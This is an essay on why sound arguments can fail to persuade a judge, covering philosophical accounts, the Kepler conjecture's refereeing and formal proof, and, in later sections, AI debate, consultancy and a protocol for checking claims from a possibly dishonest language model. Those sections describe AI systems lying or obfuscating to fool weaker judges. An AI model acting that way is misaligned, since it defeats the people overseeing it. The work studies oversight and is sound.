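# Why a sound argument can fail to persuade its judge

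## Valid, sound and convincing arguments

In logic, an argument consists of premises and a conclusion that they are meant to support. The argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. A sound argument therefore always has a true conclusion, but it may not convince the person who hears it. That person may doubt a premise, lose track of the reasoning, run out of time, or distrust the argument because they have met too many bad ones that looked like it.

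Philosophers have long written about how people can be right without being believed, and mathematicians face this problem whenever referees must judge a proof too long to read with full attention. It is now also a practical problem in artificial intelligence research, because people want to rely on answers from systems that know or calculate more than they do. One way to decide whether to accept such an answer is to have AI systems argue about it in front of a judge, meaning any person or model that must accept or reject a claim after hearing the arguments.

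### What belongs to the argument and what depends on the judge

The argument "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is valid, because the conclusion could not be false if both premises were true, but it is unsound, because some birds cannot fly.

Suppose the police accuse a man of a burglary in York, but he spent the whole evening in Leeds with only his brother for company. His defence is that he was in Leeds all evening, that nobody can be in two cities at once, and that he was therefore not in York. This argument is sound, but the jury hears it from his brother and may not believe it. A persuasive argument is one that brings a given judge to accept its conclusion, so if the jury doesn't believe the brother, the argument is sound but not persuasive. An unsound argument can also persuade. "Innocent people do not confess to burglary; he confessed; so he is guilty" can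 easily win over a jury, but it is unsound because innocent people sometimes do confess.

Whether the alibi is sound depends on its form and on where the man was that evening, not on who is on the jury. Persuasiveness and scrutinisability, however, are relative to a judge. An argument is scrutinisable for a given judge if that judge, with the time, knowledge and help available, can examine it well enough to tell whether it fails. (Writers on proofs and on AI also say "surveyable", "checkable" or "legible" for much the same thing.) Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is equally sound whoever reads it, but it is scrutinisable for a number theorist with some months to spare and colleagues to ask, and not for a politician with a free afternoon.

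Whether an argument persuades someone also doesn't show how carefully they examined it. The jury that convicts on the confession never examines the premise about innocent people, and a judge who examines an argument thoroughly may reject it because she has found the flaw.

### Carroll's Tortoise

Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a dialogue that the journal *Mind* printed in 1895, imagined a judge who grants every premise and still will not budge. Achilles and the Tortoise discuss a fragment of Euclid:

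- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise describes two readers who might not accept Z. The first agrees that Z follows from A and B but does not believe A and B. The second believes A and B but does not accept that Z must be true if they are. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat him as the second reader and to force him by logic to accept Z.

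Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept the link as a further premise, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, has Achilles write C in his notebook, and asks why he must now accept Z. Achilles answers that Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise has not yet granted this new link, so Achilles writes it down as D. The Tortoise grants D but still does not accept Z, so Achilles has to add E. When the narrator returns some months later, the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps and says that several million more are to come.

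Abeles and Moktefi (2017) point out in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, an introduction with the same title as Carroll's piece, that no logician answered the piece in his lifetime, although a logical puzzle he had published a year earlier drew responses at once. Philosophers now treat the piece as a classic. Many of them take it to show that inferring is something a judge does, beyond believing the premises. Achilles can write down the rule that licenses the step, but this only gives the Tortoise one more belief, and the Tortoise still has to take the step.

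The Tortoise is obstinate, and Achilles is probably right that such a reader should give up Euclid. But a reasonable judge can have a milder form of the same problem, when she believes the premises and honestly does not see that the conclusion follows. Extra steps make the argument longer, but they do help her if each one is small enough for her to see at once.

### Sound, cogent, convincing

George Mavrodes, in *Belief in God* (1970), distinguished whether an argument is sound from whether it is cogent or convincing for a particular person. An argument is cogent for a person if it is sound and she knows it to be sound. It is convincing for her if it is cogent for her and she also knows each premise without having had to infer it, directly or indirectly, from the conclusion. Cogency and convincingness vary from person to person because knowledge does, since knowing something requires believing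 it and people believe different things. Mavrodes did not think that truth varies in this way.

An artificial example shows why Mavrodes wanted the word "convincing" as well as "cogent". Suppose a bridge is safe, and consider this argument: either the moon is made of cheese or the bridge is safe; the moon is not made of cheese; so the bridge is safe. The argument is valid and both premises are true, so it is sound. A passer-by who knows nothing about the bridge cannot know the either-or premise, so the argument is not cogent for him. The engineer who tested the bridge knows that premise, and hence that the argument is sound, so it is cogent for her. But she knows the premise only because she already knows that the bridge is safe, so the argument is not convincing for her in Mavrodes's sense.

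Anyone can construct an argument like this for any truth whatever. Soundness by itself is cheap, then, and what costs effort is finding premises that the judge can know without first knowing the conclusion. Lecture notes for the University of Oxford's *Introduction to the Philosophy of Religion* set a similar demand: a sound argument for God's existence would be a good one if its soundness were more obvious than God's existence is. (The notes also define a looser, inductive validity, for arguments whose true premises would make a false conclusion improbable rather than impossible. Most everyday arguments are of this sort.)

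Mavrodes uses "convincing" more narrowly than "persuasive", for arguments that give a person knowledge. An unsound argument, such as the one from the confession, may well persuade twelve people, but on his definition it convinces none of them.

### Van Inwagen's ideal debate

While Mavrodes asked what an argument does for a particular person, van Inwagen (2005), in *The Problem of Evil*, asked what it would do for a perfect audience. He considered the argument from evil: an all-powerful and morally perfect God would not allow evil to exist; evil exists; so there is no God. He imagined an atheist presenting it to a hall full of agnostics while a theist tried to stop her from converting them. Everyone in the hall is highly intelligent, well informed and tireless, and the agnostics want only to reach a correct belief that they have good reason to hold. Neither debater tries to change the other's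 mind, so the atheist only has to ask whether the agnostics would accept her premises, not whether the theist would.

Hu's *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?* quotes the criterion that van Inwagen built on this picture in his 2006 book *The Problem of Evil*. An argument for a claim succeeds if and only if someone could use it, under ideal circumstances and against an ideal opponent, to bring ideal agnostics to believe the claim. The circumstances include a quiet room, a blackboard, and as much chalk and time as anyone wants. According to the summary of van Inwagen's lectures in the Gifford Archives' *The Problem of Evil and the Argument from Evil* (2002), an argument that cannot do this even "given world enough and time" is a failure.

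The opponent's job is easier than the proponent's because he does not have to show that any premise is false. He can tell a story in which one of them is false, and if the agnostics cannot rule the story out, they stay agnostic. But the story has to describe a real possibility. Van Inwagen compares the opponent to a defence lawyer, who would not persuade a jury by saying that, for all they know, his client has an identical twin of whom every record has vanished.

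A sound argument can therefore fail this test, since a premise may be true while the agnostics still see a real chance that it is false. An unsound argument can also pass, because the agnostics share the beliefs of their time and culture, including the false ones. As Hu notes, van Inwagen accepts that an argument for the infinity of space might have succeeded with an eighteenth-century audience and yet fail with one today.

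Hu gives a reason for judging an argument's success by ideal listeners rather than actual audiences. If success were relative to actual audiences, Wiles's proof would succeed with mathematicians and fail with politicians, merely because the politicians cannot follow it. People could then dismiss any difficult argument as "not a good argument for me" without trying to understand it. This worry seems fair for the word "successful", which is a word of praise, but it does not apply to "persuasive", which only describes an effect.

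However, van Inwagen's idealised audience leaves out most of the difficulties an actual judge faces. Because his listeners have unlimited time and perfect logical acumen, they never find a proof too long or get stuck on a step. The main difficulty left to study is doubt about premises.

### Is the standard too high?

Van Inwagen concludes that no argument for any substantive philosophical thesis passes the test. He still considers it lenient, having rejected one test that requires an argument to convince every sane and rational person and another that requires it to convert a determined opponent. Fischer and Tognazzini (2007), in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure*, find it puzzling that he rejects these harsher tests because no philosophical argument could meet them, yet keeps a test that, by his own account, none meets either. They suggest counting an argument as successful if it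 makes neutral agnostics more inclined to accept the claim, perhaps by some minimum amount. They admit that this sketch has problems. For example, if a claim is very probable to begin with, even a dull argument would move a neutral listener a long way toward accepting it.

Hanna (2014) objects in *Philosophical success* that van Inwagen never says how much evidence the ideal agnostics require. Van Inwagen often compares them to a criminal jury, which suggests proof beyond reasonable doubt. But a criminal jury's standard is so strict because the jury decides whether to hold someone liable as well as what to believe. Hanna would use the weakest standard at which the argument could give its hearers knowledge if its conclusion is true. He wavers between "more likely than not" and "substantially more likely than not". So whether an argument succeeds with a given audience may depend on the threshold,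 and any judge's threshold ought to depend partly on what the verdict is for.

Kelly and McGrath (2017), in *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?*, deny that the disagreement among actual philosophers is good evidence that no argument meets van Inwagen's standard, and they also object to the standard itself. Hu sets out the second objection roughly as follows. If any argument is a success, then a short and transparently valid argument for a philosophical thesis, from premises that everybody knows, is one. But a perfectly rational person already believes whatever follows from the things she knows, so she would have believed the conclusion before the debate began. There can therefore be no ideal agnostics for the argument to convert, and even the best possible argument fails the test.

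Hu answers that even a perfect reasoner has to consider two facts together before she can draw anything from them. Someone may know that flowers are the reproductive structures of plants, and that people send flowers to graves, without ever having considered the two facts together, and an argument can bring them together for her. An obvious objection is that agnostics with endless patience could have worked through every small combination of known facts beforehand. Hu responds by proposing that they receive their endless patience only when the debate starts. This rescues the definition but makes the audience less ideal, and I think the objection still has some force, because a judge who could see every consequence of what she knows would have no use for arguments of this kind.

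Ballantyne (2013), in *Knockdown Arguments*, considers arguments that are supposed to leave no rational room for dissent. He quotes van Inwagen, who once thought that Church's Thesis, a thesis in mathematics, could be proven but changed his mind when he learned that an authority, László Kalmár, doubted the argument. Ballantyne rejects expert agreement as the test of a knockdown argument, because experts may share a bias and some may never have heard of the argument. He instead calls an argument knockdown if anyone who understood it, and had no reason to doubt that they understood it, would be strongly irrational not to accept its conclusion on the basis of its premises. If biased people reject such an argument, he holds that the fault is theirs rather than the argument's.

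An example motivates the clause about doubting one's own understanding. Claire follows a knockdown argument, but she has excellent though misleading evidence that she has just eaten peyote, a cactus that disturbs thinking. She rightly holds back from accepting the conclusion, even though nothing is wrong with the argument or her grasp of it.

Ballantyne argues that anyone who accepts knockdown arguments in the sciences should accept some in philosophy. Van Inwagen allows them in geology, where it is an established fact that the continents move. But if the continents move, then there is motion and something exists, and these are philosophical theses that some philosophers have doubted. One could object that geologists merely assume an external world, which sceptics question. Ballantyne replies that van Inwagen cannot object in this way, because his own metaphysics builds on scientific results.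 This reply works against van Inwagen but much less well against the sceptic. The theses are also rather minimal. They suggest that a philosophical argument can meet a high standard, but they are not much help in judging whether an argument about God or free will can.

### Five grounds for turning down a sound argument

A reasonable judge who is not ideal can turn down a sound argument on at least five grounds.

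- She doubts a premise that is true. Physicists of the nineteenth century had, as Ballantyne argues, the best of reasons to believe in the ether, a medium that supposedly carried light, and an argument that started from the premise "there is no ether" would have got nowhere with them.
- She cannot follow a step. A listener may grant that a hall holds 367 people and that the calendar has only 366 dates, and not see why two people in the hall must share a birthday.
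- She cannot get through the length. An auditor who could check any single entry in a ledger cannot check all 400,000 of them by tomorrow.
- She cannot tell it from a wrong argument of the same appearance. A familiar piece of school algebra "proves" that 1 equals 2 by means of a hidden division by zero, and a pupil who has fallen for it once has some reason to distrust the next page of algebra, even if that page is correct.
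- She cannot tell what the conclusion says. Ballantyne considers the worry that no argument could be knockdown for the existence of "ultimate reality" if nobody can determine what the phrase means.

These grounds need different remedies, which sometimes conflict. More evidence may settle a doubt about a premise, and plainer wording may make the conclusion clear. Smaller steps help a judge who is stuck, but they make the argument longer, and the small chance of error at each step adds up. A judge who has read four hundred pages and found nothing wrong is then a little like Claire, because she has good reason to doubt her own reading even if she made no mistake.

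The look-alike problem is the worst, because a judge can find nothing wrong with a sound argument and still doubt it, knowing that a wrong argument could have looked the same to her. More reading will not help if even careful readers can't spot the wrong ones. This happens with obfuscated arguments, which are so large that neither side can find the error even when both know there is one. If the judge treats all arguments that look like this the same way, she will either accept some falsehoods or reject some truths.

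### Two errors, and a second meaning of "soundness"

A false acceptance occurs when a judge accepts a false claim, and a false rejection when a judge rejects a true one. Suppose two judges each hear the same 100 claims, of which 50 are true. A lenient judge accepts 45 of the true claims and 10 of the false ones. A strict judge accepts 35 of the true claims and none of the false ones. Both rule correctly 85 times out of 100, but the lenient judge makes 10 false acceptances and 5 false rejections, while the strict judge makes no false acceptances and 15 false rejections. A single figure for accuracy does not show this difference, which matters a great deal if one kind of error is much worse than the other.

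Theorists who study methods of checking call a procedure sound if it rarely or never accepts a false claim, whatever a dishonest arguer puts forward. They call it complete if it rarely or never rejects a true claim for which an honest arguer makes the proper case. Soundness in this sense describes how a judge behaves and has no direct connection with the soundness of an argument. On its record, the strict judge above is sound, but it may have rejected fifteen sound arguments. Even a useless judge that rejects everything is sound. To avoid confusion, it is best to keep "sound" for arguments and to use "false acceptance" and "false rejection" for judges, so that a judge who turns down a sound argument is said to make a false rejection.

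A comment beneath the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* states both demands for arguments that break a large question into smaller ones. Every correct answer should have a breakdown that a human can verify piece by piece, and the human should never verify an incorrect answer when the answers to the smaller questions are correct. Either demand is easy to meet without the other.

### Debate and consultancy

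Debate, as a method of AI oversight, resembles van Inwagen's hall with an ordinary listener in place of the perfect ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each system only for winning. In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument, in which each side has a strong incentive to choose its best point, without surveying all the destinations or considerations. The method depends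 on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

They assume a weaker judge because they want the method for those cases. If a person can recognise a good answer, she can reward it without a debate. She may be unable to do so when the flaw in an answer is too subtle for her to notice, or when a criticism of the answer has a subtle flaw of its own. They use the board game Go as an analogy. A novice cannot evaluate a move by a superhuman program, but she can let a second copy of the program reply, let the two play to the end, and count the score. In an idealised mathematical model, a judge limited to polynomial-time computations (roughly, ones whose length grows manageably with the size of the question) can decide every problem in the class PSPACE if both debaters play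 perfectly. By checking single answers without a debate, the same judge reaches only the class NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify. This judge has limited computation but makes no mistakes in using it. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* considers a judge who can be fooled, and concedes that if a dishonest debater can always find another convincing rebuttal, she cannot tell an honest exchange from a dishonest one.

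Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer and is rewarded if the judge accepts it. In a common version of the experiment, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer about half the time. The judge does not know whether the assigned answer is right, but she may question the consultant before ruling. As in debate, she is weaker than the AI system because she lacks some knowledge or skill that the question requires. Consultancy has no opponent with an interest in exposing the consultant's errors, so researchers can estimate how much the opponent contributes to debate by comparing how often judges rule correctly under the two methods.

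## The Kepler conjecture: a proof its referees could not certify

The judges of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture were twelve referees, who worked on it for years and gave up before they could certify it. The conjecture, which Johannes Kepler published in 1611, is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. This arrangement, called the face-centred cubic packing, fills π/√18 of space, or about 74 per cent. Because the packing is infinite, its density is defined as the share of a sphere that the balls fill, in the limit as the sphere grows.

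Most mathematicians believed the conjecture by the 1990s, but they had reason to distrust proofs of it. Wu-Yi Hsiang, a professor at Berkeley, claimed a proof around 1990, and Hales published explicit counterexamples to Hsiang's work in 1994. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the field was "toxic" for a few years until the dispute ended in his favour.

### The proof and its programs

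Hales announced his own proof in August 1998, together with Samuel Ferguson, who had recently finished a doctorate under him. The e-mail announcing it, *Kepler conjecture* (1998), put the written part at well over 250 pages and the code and data files at over 3 gigabytes. Hales's *Sphere Packings in 3 Dimensions* puts the code at well over 40,000 lines, and his *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) gives the original running time as about 2,000 hours.

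Hales assumed that a denser packing existed and tried to derive a contradiction. He divided space into cells around the centres of the balls so that any denser packing would have to contain at least one ball with unusually crowded surroundings. This reduced a question about infinitely many balls to one about a single ball and its near neighbours. He represented each possible arrangement of neighbours as a graph, with a point for each ball and a line between points whose balls are close together. He proved that in a denser packing at least one of these graphs would have to meet a long list of conditions, and he called graphs that met them "tame". A program listed all the tame graphs, several thousand of them. Hales then had to show, for each one, that no arrangement of balls with that graph could exceed Kepler's density.

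The conditions on the balls are nonlinear and hard to solve, so the programs mostly worked with weaker, linear ones. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, illustrate this with a toy example. Suppose that x is at least 2 and x + x² is at most 3. Replacing x² with a new variable y, and keeping only the fact that y is at least 4, makes the conditions linear. Then x + y must be both at least 6 and at most 3, so no such x exists. A linear program is a problem of maximising or minimising a linear quantity under linear conditions. The 1998 proof needed about 100,000 of them, each with perhaps 200 variables and 1,000 conditions.

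### What the referees could check

The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, whereas most journals use one to three. They held seminars on the proof for whole academic years. They could not inspect all of the code and data, and rerunning the programs would not have shown that they did what the proof required. So the referees ran consistency checks, reconstructed the thinking behind each step, and studied the assumptions and logic behind the code. Hales and colleagues quote the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias as saying that the referees checked many specific assertions in detail and found them essentially correct in every case. Lagarias's 2000 survey, *Bounds for Local Density of Sphere Packings and the Kepler Conjecture*, describes the proof as apparently sound but so long and complicated that any one person would find it difficult to check.

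Fejes Tóth reported that the panel was 99 per cent certain of the proof. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, then wrote to Hales that the referees had not been able to certify it and never would, because they had run out of energy. He left open whether a clearer manuscript would have led them to a definite answer. Hales and Ferguson had written the papers as the work progressed, the notation changed from one paper to the next, and they did not want to spend another year rewriting. Some of the difficulty therefore came from the presentation, and the same twelve referees might have found a better-written version of the argument easier to check.

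The *Annals* printed a 121-page paper in 2005. The full proof came out in *Discrete and Computational Geometry* in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales submitted it. The editors of the *Annals* also issued a policy on computer-assisted proofs, under which referees need not check the computer part line by line but do examine the steps taken to eliminate or minimise possible sources of error.

Ninety-nine per cent certainty would probably be enough for a criminal jury to convict, but mathematicians already believed the conjecture and wanted a proof to remove the remaining doubt. The referees were right to hold back. Hales and colleagues report that the proof as printed in 2006 contained an error in its "main estimate", the most technically demanding part of the text. Years of review had not revealed the error. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues,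 2009) corrected it. Strictly speaking, then, the printed argument was not sound, although its conclusion was true and the error was repairable.

### How a proof assistant works

In January 2003, with the review still unresolved, Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof. The name contains the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". He has since written that he started the project out of frustration and to bypass the referees. A formal proof spells out every inference in a strict logical language, so that a program called a proof assistant can check it.

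The Flyspeck team mainly used a proof assistant called HOL Light. Its core, called the kernel, is a few hundred lines of code with ten basic rules of inference and three mathematical axioms. The rest of the program can search for a proof in any way, but only the kernel can create a theorem, and it does so only by applying its rules to axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. A mistake elsewhere in the program can make a proof fail, but it should not be able to produce a false theorem. People who rely on HOL Light therefore mainly have to trust the kernel, which is short enough for specialists to read closely.

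Arithmetic goes through the kernel too, which makes it very slow. Suppose we want to show that x − arctan x is positive for every x between 1 and 2. The program cannot check every x, so it computes intervals that are certain to contain the right value. If it bounds x and arctan x separately and subtracts, it gets an interval from −0.11 to 1.22, which doesn't settle the sign. If it instead uses the function's value and slope at the midpoint and a bound on its curvature, it gets an interval from 0.108 to 0.927, which shows that the function is positive throughout. When the interval is still too wide, the program divides the range of x into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation on each. Flyspeck needed nearly a thousand inequalities of this kind, most of them much harder, in up to six variables. Checking them took about 5,000 processor-hours.

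### What Flyspeck cost

The team finished in 2014. The official account has 22 authors, and Hales puts the effort at 20 work years, as he had predicted in 2003. The proof scripts run to about half a million lines.

Much of the work went into revising the mathematics rather than translating it into formal language. As Hales revised his text to make every detail explicit, it grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared that it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a better way to divide space, which made the text much shorter but required longer computer calculations. Hales writes that he asked himself every week whether revising the proof or formalising it would help more, and that he always chose revision until shortly before the end. He and his colleagues therefore formalised a new version of the proof, which they call the blueprint, and they say that they cannot vouch for the original.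 They corrected hundreds of small errors along the way and found a bug in the old program that listed the tame graphs. The bug had done no harm in the original proof, but it had caused an early draft of the blueprint to miss two graphs.

Hales is fairly critical of the result. One part of the proof, the classification of tame graphs, exists only in a different proof assistant, Isabelle. The team translated the statement of that result into HOL Light by hand and assumed it there without proof, and Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project. He also regrets building on an old program that was not written with verification in mind. He had to verify a version that had been translated into the programming language ML, then into Isabelle, then into HOL Light, and found this "a very unpleasant experience".

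### A different judge

The conjecture was as true when the referees gave up as when Flyspeck ended, but the project changed who or what did the checking and what they had to check. The referees had to follow hundreds of pages, and they could study how the programs worked but not the calculations themselves. With the formal proof, the kernel checks the inferences, and people check that the final statement and its definitions mean what they should, that nobody has slipped in an extra axiom, and that the software is in order. Hales and colleagues note that only a small part of this needs a specialist in the mathematics. They also quote the advice of Mark Adams, who audited the project, that an auditor should assume malicious intent and not rely on innocent errors being improbable. Referees do not normally read a colleague's paper this way, but the approach suits a judge who has no reason to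 trust the arguer.

The statement that people have to check is short. For every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a constant c such that, for every r of at least 1, a sphere of radius r around the origin contains at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

centres of balls. Dividing by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r, and the second term vanishes as the sphere grows.

Scharf (2017), in *On a Detail in Hales's "Dense Sphere Packings"*, points out that because "for every packing" comes before "there is a constant", each packing may have its own c. This makes the statement trivially true for finite packings. If a packing has only 500 balls, for example, c = 500 works whatever the arrangement. Bounding the density of finite packings requires a single constant for all of them, and Scharf followed Hales's proof to calculate that 24,373 will do. Her bound is very loose. Density can never exceed 1, so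 the bound is informative only when the sphere's radius is more than about 94,000 times that of the balls.

In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) treat this as the clearest documented case of a formal statement with a quantifier in the wrong place. That seems too strong, because the traditional conjecture concerns the limit for each packing separately, and c/r goes to zero even if c differs between packings. Hales and colleagues had also said that they formalised the weaker version and that a uniform constant exists, and Scharf presents her result as a supplement. Still, a proof assistant could not have shown a reader which version mathematicians wanted, and the same difficulty became much more serious with OpenAI's machine-written proofs of 2026.

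### Must a proof be surveyable?

Philosophers had been arguing about such proofs since the 1970s. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to many cases that a computer checked. Thomas Tymoczko, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), held that a proof must be convincing, surveyable and formalisable. No mathematician could survey Appel and Haken's proof, because part of it was done only by computer. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem on this basis has changed the meaning of "proof" and let a kind of experiment into mathematics.

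The review of Hales's proof fits Tymoczko's description fairly well. American Scientist's *The Proof Is in the Packing* reports that Robert Connelly of Cornell University expected the checking to be more like replicating an experiment than reading line by line. But Flyspeck is a difficulty for Tymoczko, because nobody can survey half a million lines of proof script. By his standard the formal proof is no better than the one of 1998, yet it removed doubts that the referees could not. Tymoczko could answer that running the scripts is itself an experiment. That is true, but someone doing long multiplication on paper also relies on a physical process going right.

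Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in *Computer Proof* (1980) that readers need surveyability to find out whether they have a proof, but that it is not part of what makes something a proof. On this view a computer is a new means of surveying, and mathematicians can adopt it without changing what they mean by "proof". Teller's distinction is close to the one between soundness and scrutinisability, and it explains why the panel's exhaustion had no bearing on whether Hales's argument worked. However, the team had to rebuild that argument before a computer could check it, so making an argument checkable may mean replacing it with another argument for the same conclusion.

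Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, three computer scientists, raised a different objection in 1979. As Kallel and El Louadi summarise it, mathematicians come to trust a theorem because many people read, doubt, simplify, teach and use it, but formal verifications of programs are too long and dull for this, so they cannot earn the same trust. Cambridge University Press' *Proving the Kepler Conjecture* (2017) describes the 1998 proof in almost the same terms, as too much for "the ordinary social processes of mathematics". But these processes continued after Flyspeck. Marchal simplified the argument, one of its inequalities helped to settle two other open problems in geometry, and Josef Urban and an anonymous referee each reran the whole verification. Adams replayed the main part in HOL Zero, a separate proof assistant. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that nobody would read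 such a proof from end to end, but they seem to have underestimated how much people could do by reading the kernel and the definitions and running the rest.

The objection about understanding is stronger, because Flyspeck does much more to establish that the conjecture is true than to explain why. The mathematician Pierre Deligne said of computer-aided proofs that he believes a proof if he understands it, and five hours of successful checking on a laptop would not give him that understanding.

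In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009), Kenny Easwaran asked why mathematicians reject some extremely reliable arguments. Mathematicians can test whether a large number is prime by trying randomly chosen numbers against it, and the chance of error soon becomes tiny. But readers have to trust that the author chose the numbers at random rather than picking ones that gave the desired answer. Easwaran calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert would become convinced by considering its steps alone. The 1998 proof was hard to transfer in this sense because, after years of work, the referees still had to take much of the code on trust.

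Whether the formal proof is transferable depends on how strictly one reads "considering its steps", since no expert will consider them all. But an expert who distrusts Hales entirely can download the scripts, read the definitions, compare the hand-translated statement with its Isabelle original, and run the main verification in about five hours. Checking the inequalities takes far more computing power, and most readers will trust those who reran that part. They do not have to trust the author, though, and Easwaran wanted proofs to do without that kind of trust.

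## Accepting a long argument after spot checks

Anyone who checks only part of a long argument, as the referees of the Kepler proof did, has to decide whether to accept the whole. Even someone who checks all of it has to allow for her own mistakes.

David Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that the rules of mathematics are certain but the people who apply them can make mistakes. He thought we should therefore finish a calculation by asking how often we have gone wrong before, and be less confident the more intricate the question is. He concluded that "all knowledge degenerates into probability" in this way.

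Suppose a clerk gets one addition in 1,000 wrong, and her errors are independent. She completes 100 additions without an error about 90 per cent of the time, but 1,000 only about 37 per cent. Hume also reasoned from the total back to the steps. If every addition were certain, the total would be certain too. Nobody is entirely certain of a long total, so he concluded that nobody is entirely certain of a single addition.

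Hume thought that checking could restore some of the lost confidence. A mathematician trusts his proof more each time he goes over it, still more when his friends approve, and most when the learned world accepts it. Merchants rely on the structure of their accounts as well as the accountant's skill. Hume presumably meant double-entry bookkeeping, in which two separately calculated totals must agree.

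Thomas Reid observed in *Of Reasoning* (1785) that a conclusion can be no better supported than the weakest link in the chain leading to it. It can be much worse supported than that. Each of the clerk's 100 additions is 99.9 per cent reliable, but the whole chain is only about 90 per cent reliable. Reid also objected that Hume had confused the argument with the person judging it. He argued that a demonstration remains a demonstration whatever anyone thinks of it, and that an argument with a false step is no demonstration at all, rather than a weak one. He was right about soundness, but Hume was asking how confident a fallible reader should be, and Reid agreed that such a reader should be modest.

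Hume then argued that because our estimate of our own reliability is also fallible, we must lower our confidence to allow for that, lower it again for possible errors in the allowance, and so on until no confidence remains. Most of his critics think he went wrong at this step. The main reply is that the first estimate may be too low as well as too high. If the clerk puts her reliability at 90 per cent, then reflects that it could equally well be 85 or 95, the average is still 90. Even if every new doubt lowered her confidence, it would not have to vanish. If successive doubts multiplied it by 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, she would keep 89 per cent of her original confidence.

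*Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes the philosopher David Stove, who called Hume's argument "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". *Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise* defends the argument on the ground that, for Hume, probability is partly the force with which an idea strikes the mind, and a longer chain of ideas delivers its conclusion with less force. Each reflection lengthens the chain, so it weakens belief even when its result is favourable. This may describe how belief fades, but it does not explain why the clerk ought to lower her estimate. The point about long calculations holds either way, because the slips in them occur in separate steps and their chances add up.

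### Questioning an AI's argument piece by piece

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) propose a procedure for a person judging an argument she could not have produced herself. The arguer is a large language model (LLM), which may be much more capable than she is and may be dishonest. As in consultancy, no opponent points her to faulty subclaims.

In their running example, an AI system proposes a conference schedule and claims that the schedule has no conflicts. The organiser can list everything this requires, for instance that nobody speaks in two rooms at once. The review then goes as follows.

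1. The organiser fixes the claim, the records to check it against, the maximum number of rounds, and the amount of evidence she needs. If the AI system later changes the schedule, a new review begins.
2. The AI system states its case.
3. The organiser asks about one part of the case, the AI system supplies the details, and she checks them.
4. If the check fails, she rejects the claim at once. If it passes, she counts it as evidence.
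5. She accepts the claim as soon as she has enough evidence, and rejects it if the rounds run out first.

The judge may also ask for clarification, but this uses up a round and gives her no evidence. A passed check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known minimum chance of failing it, however the AI system answers. A random draw from the full list meets this condition, because if at least one of J requirements fails, the draw picks a failing one with probability at least 1/J. A question that the AI system has steered her towards gives no such guarantee. She can still follow her suspicions if she keeps a fixed chance of making a random draw in every round, and counts each passed check only as the amount of evidence that the random draws guarantee.

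### The two guarantees

Let q be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be a lower limit on the chance that she does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every check she bungles lets the false claim through. A false claim then passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The judge's evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. She accepts when it reaches 1/δ, where δ is the chance of false acceptance she will tolerate. If δ is 5 per cent, the threshold is 20.

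The judge accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the AI system does (Theorem 1). Her evidence is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and stakes everything in each round. If the claim is false, the gambler wins each round with probability at most q̄, and a win multiplies her money by 1/q̄, so she cannot gain on average. Her chance of ever turning 1 into 20 is therefore at most one in twenty. Reaching 20 does not mean that the claim is 95 per cent likely, because the evidence is not the probability that the claim is true.

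Theorem 2 concerns true claims. Let a be a lower limit on the chance that an honest AI system answers adequately, meaning truthfully and with everything the check requires. If K passed checks are enough to reach the threshold, the person accepts a true claim with probability at least

(a₁c₁) × (a₂c₂) × … × (a_K c_K).

The rounds do not have to be independent, but the limits must hold in each round whatever has happened before. The limit c must hold even if the AI system gives accurate answers in a form that makes them hard to check, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an average success rate among volunteers would not establish it. The guarantees also cover only one review of one claim. If an organiser reviewed twenty faulty schedules, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, she would have about a 64 per cent chance of accepting at least one.

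### An illustration with ten requirements

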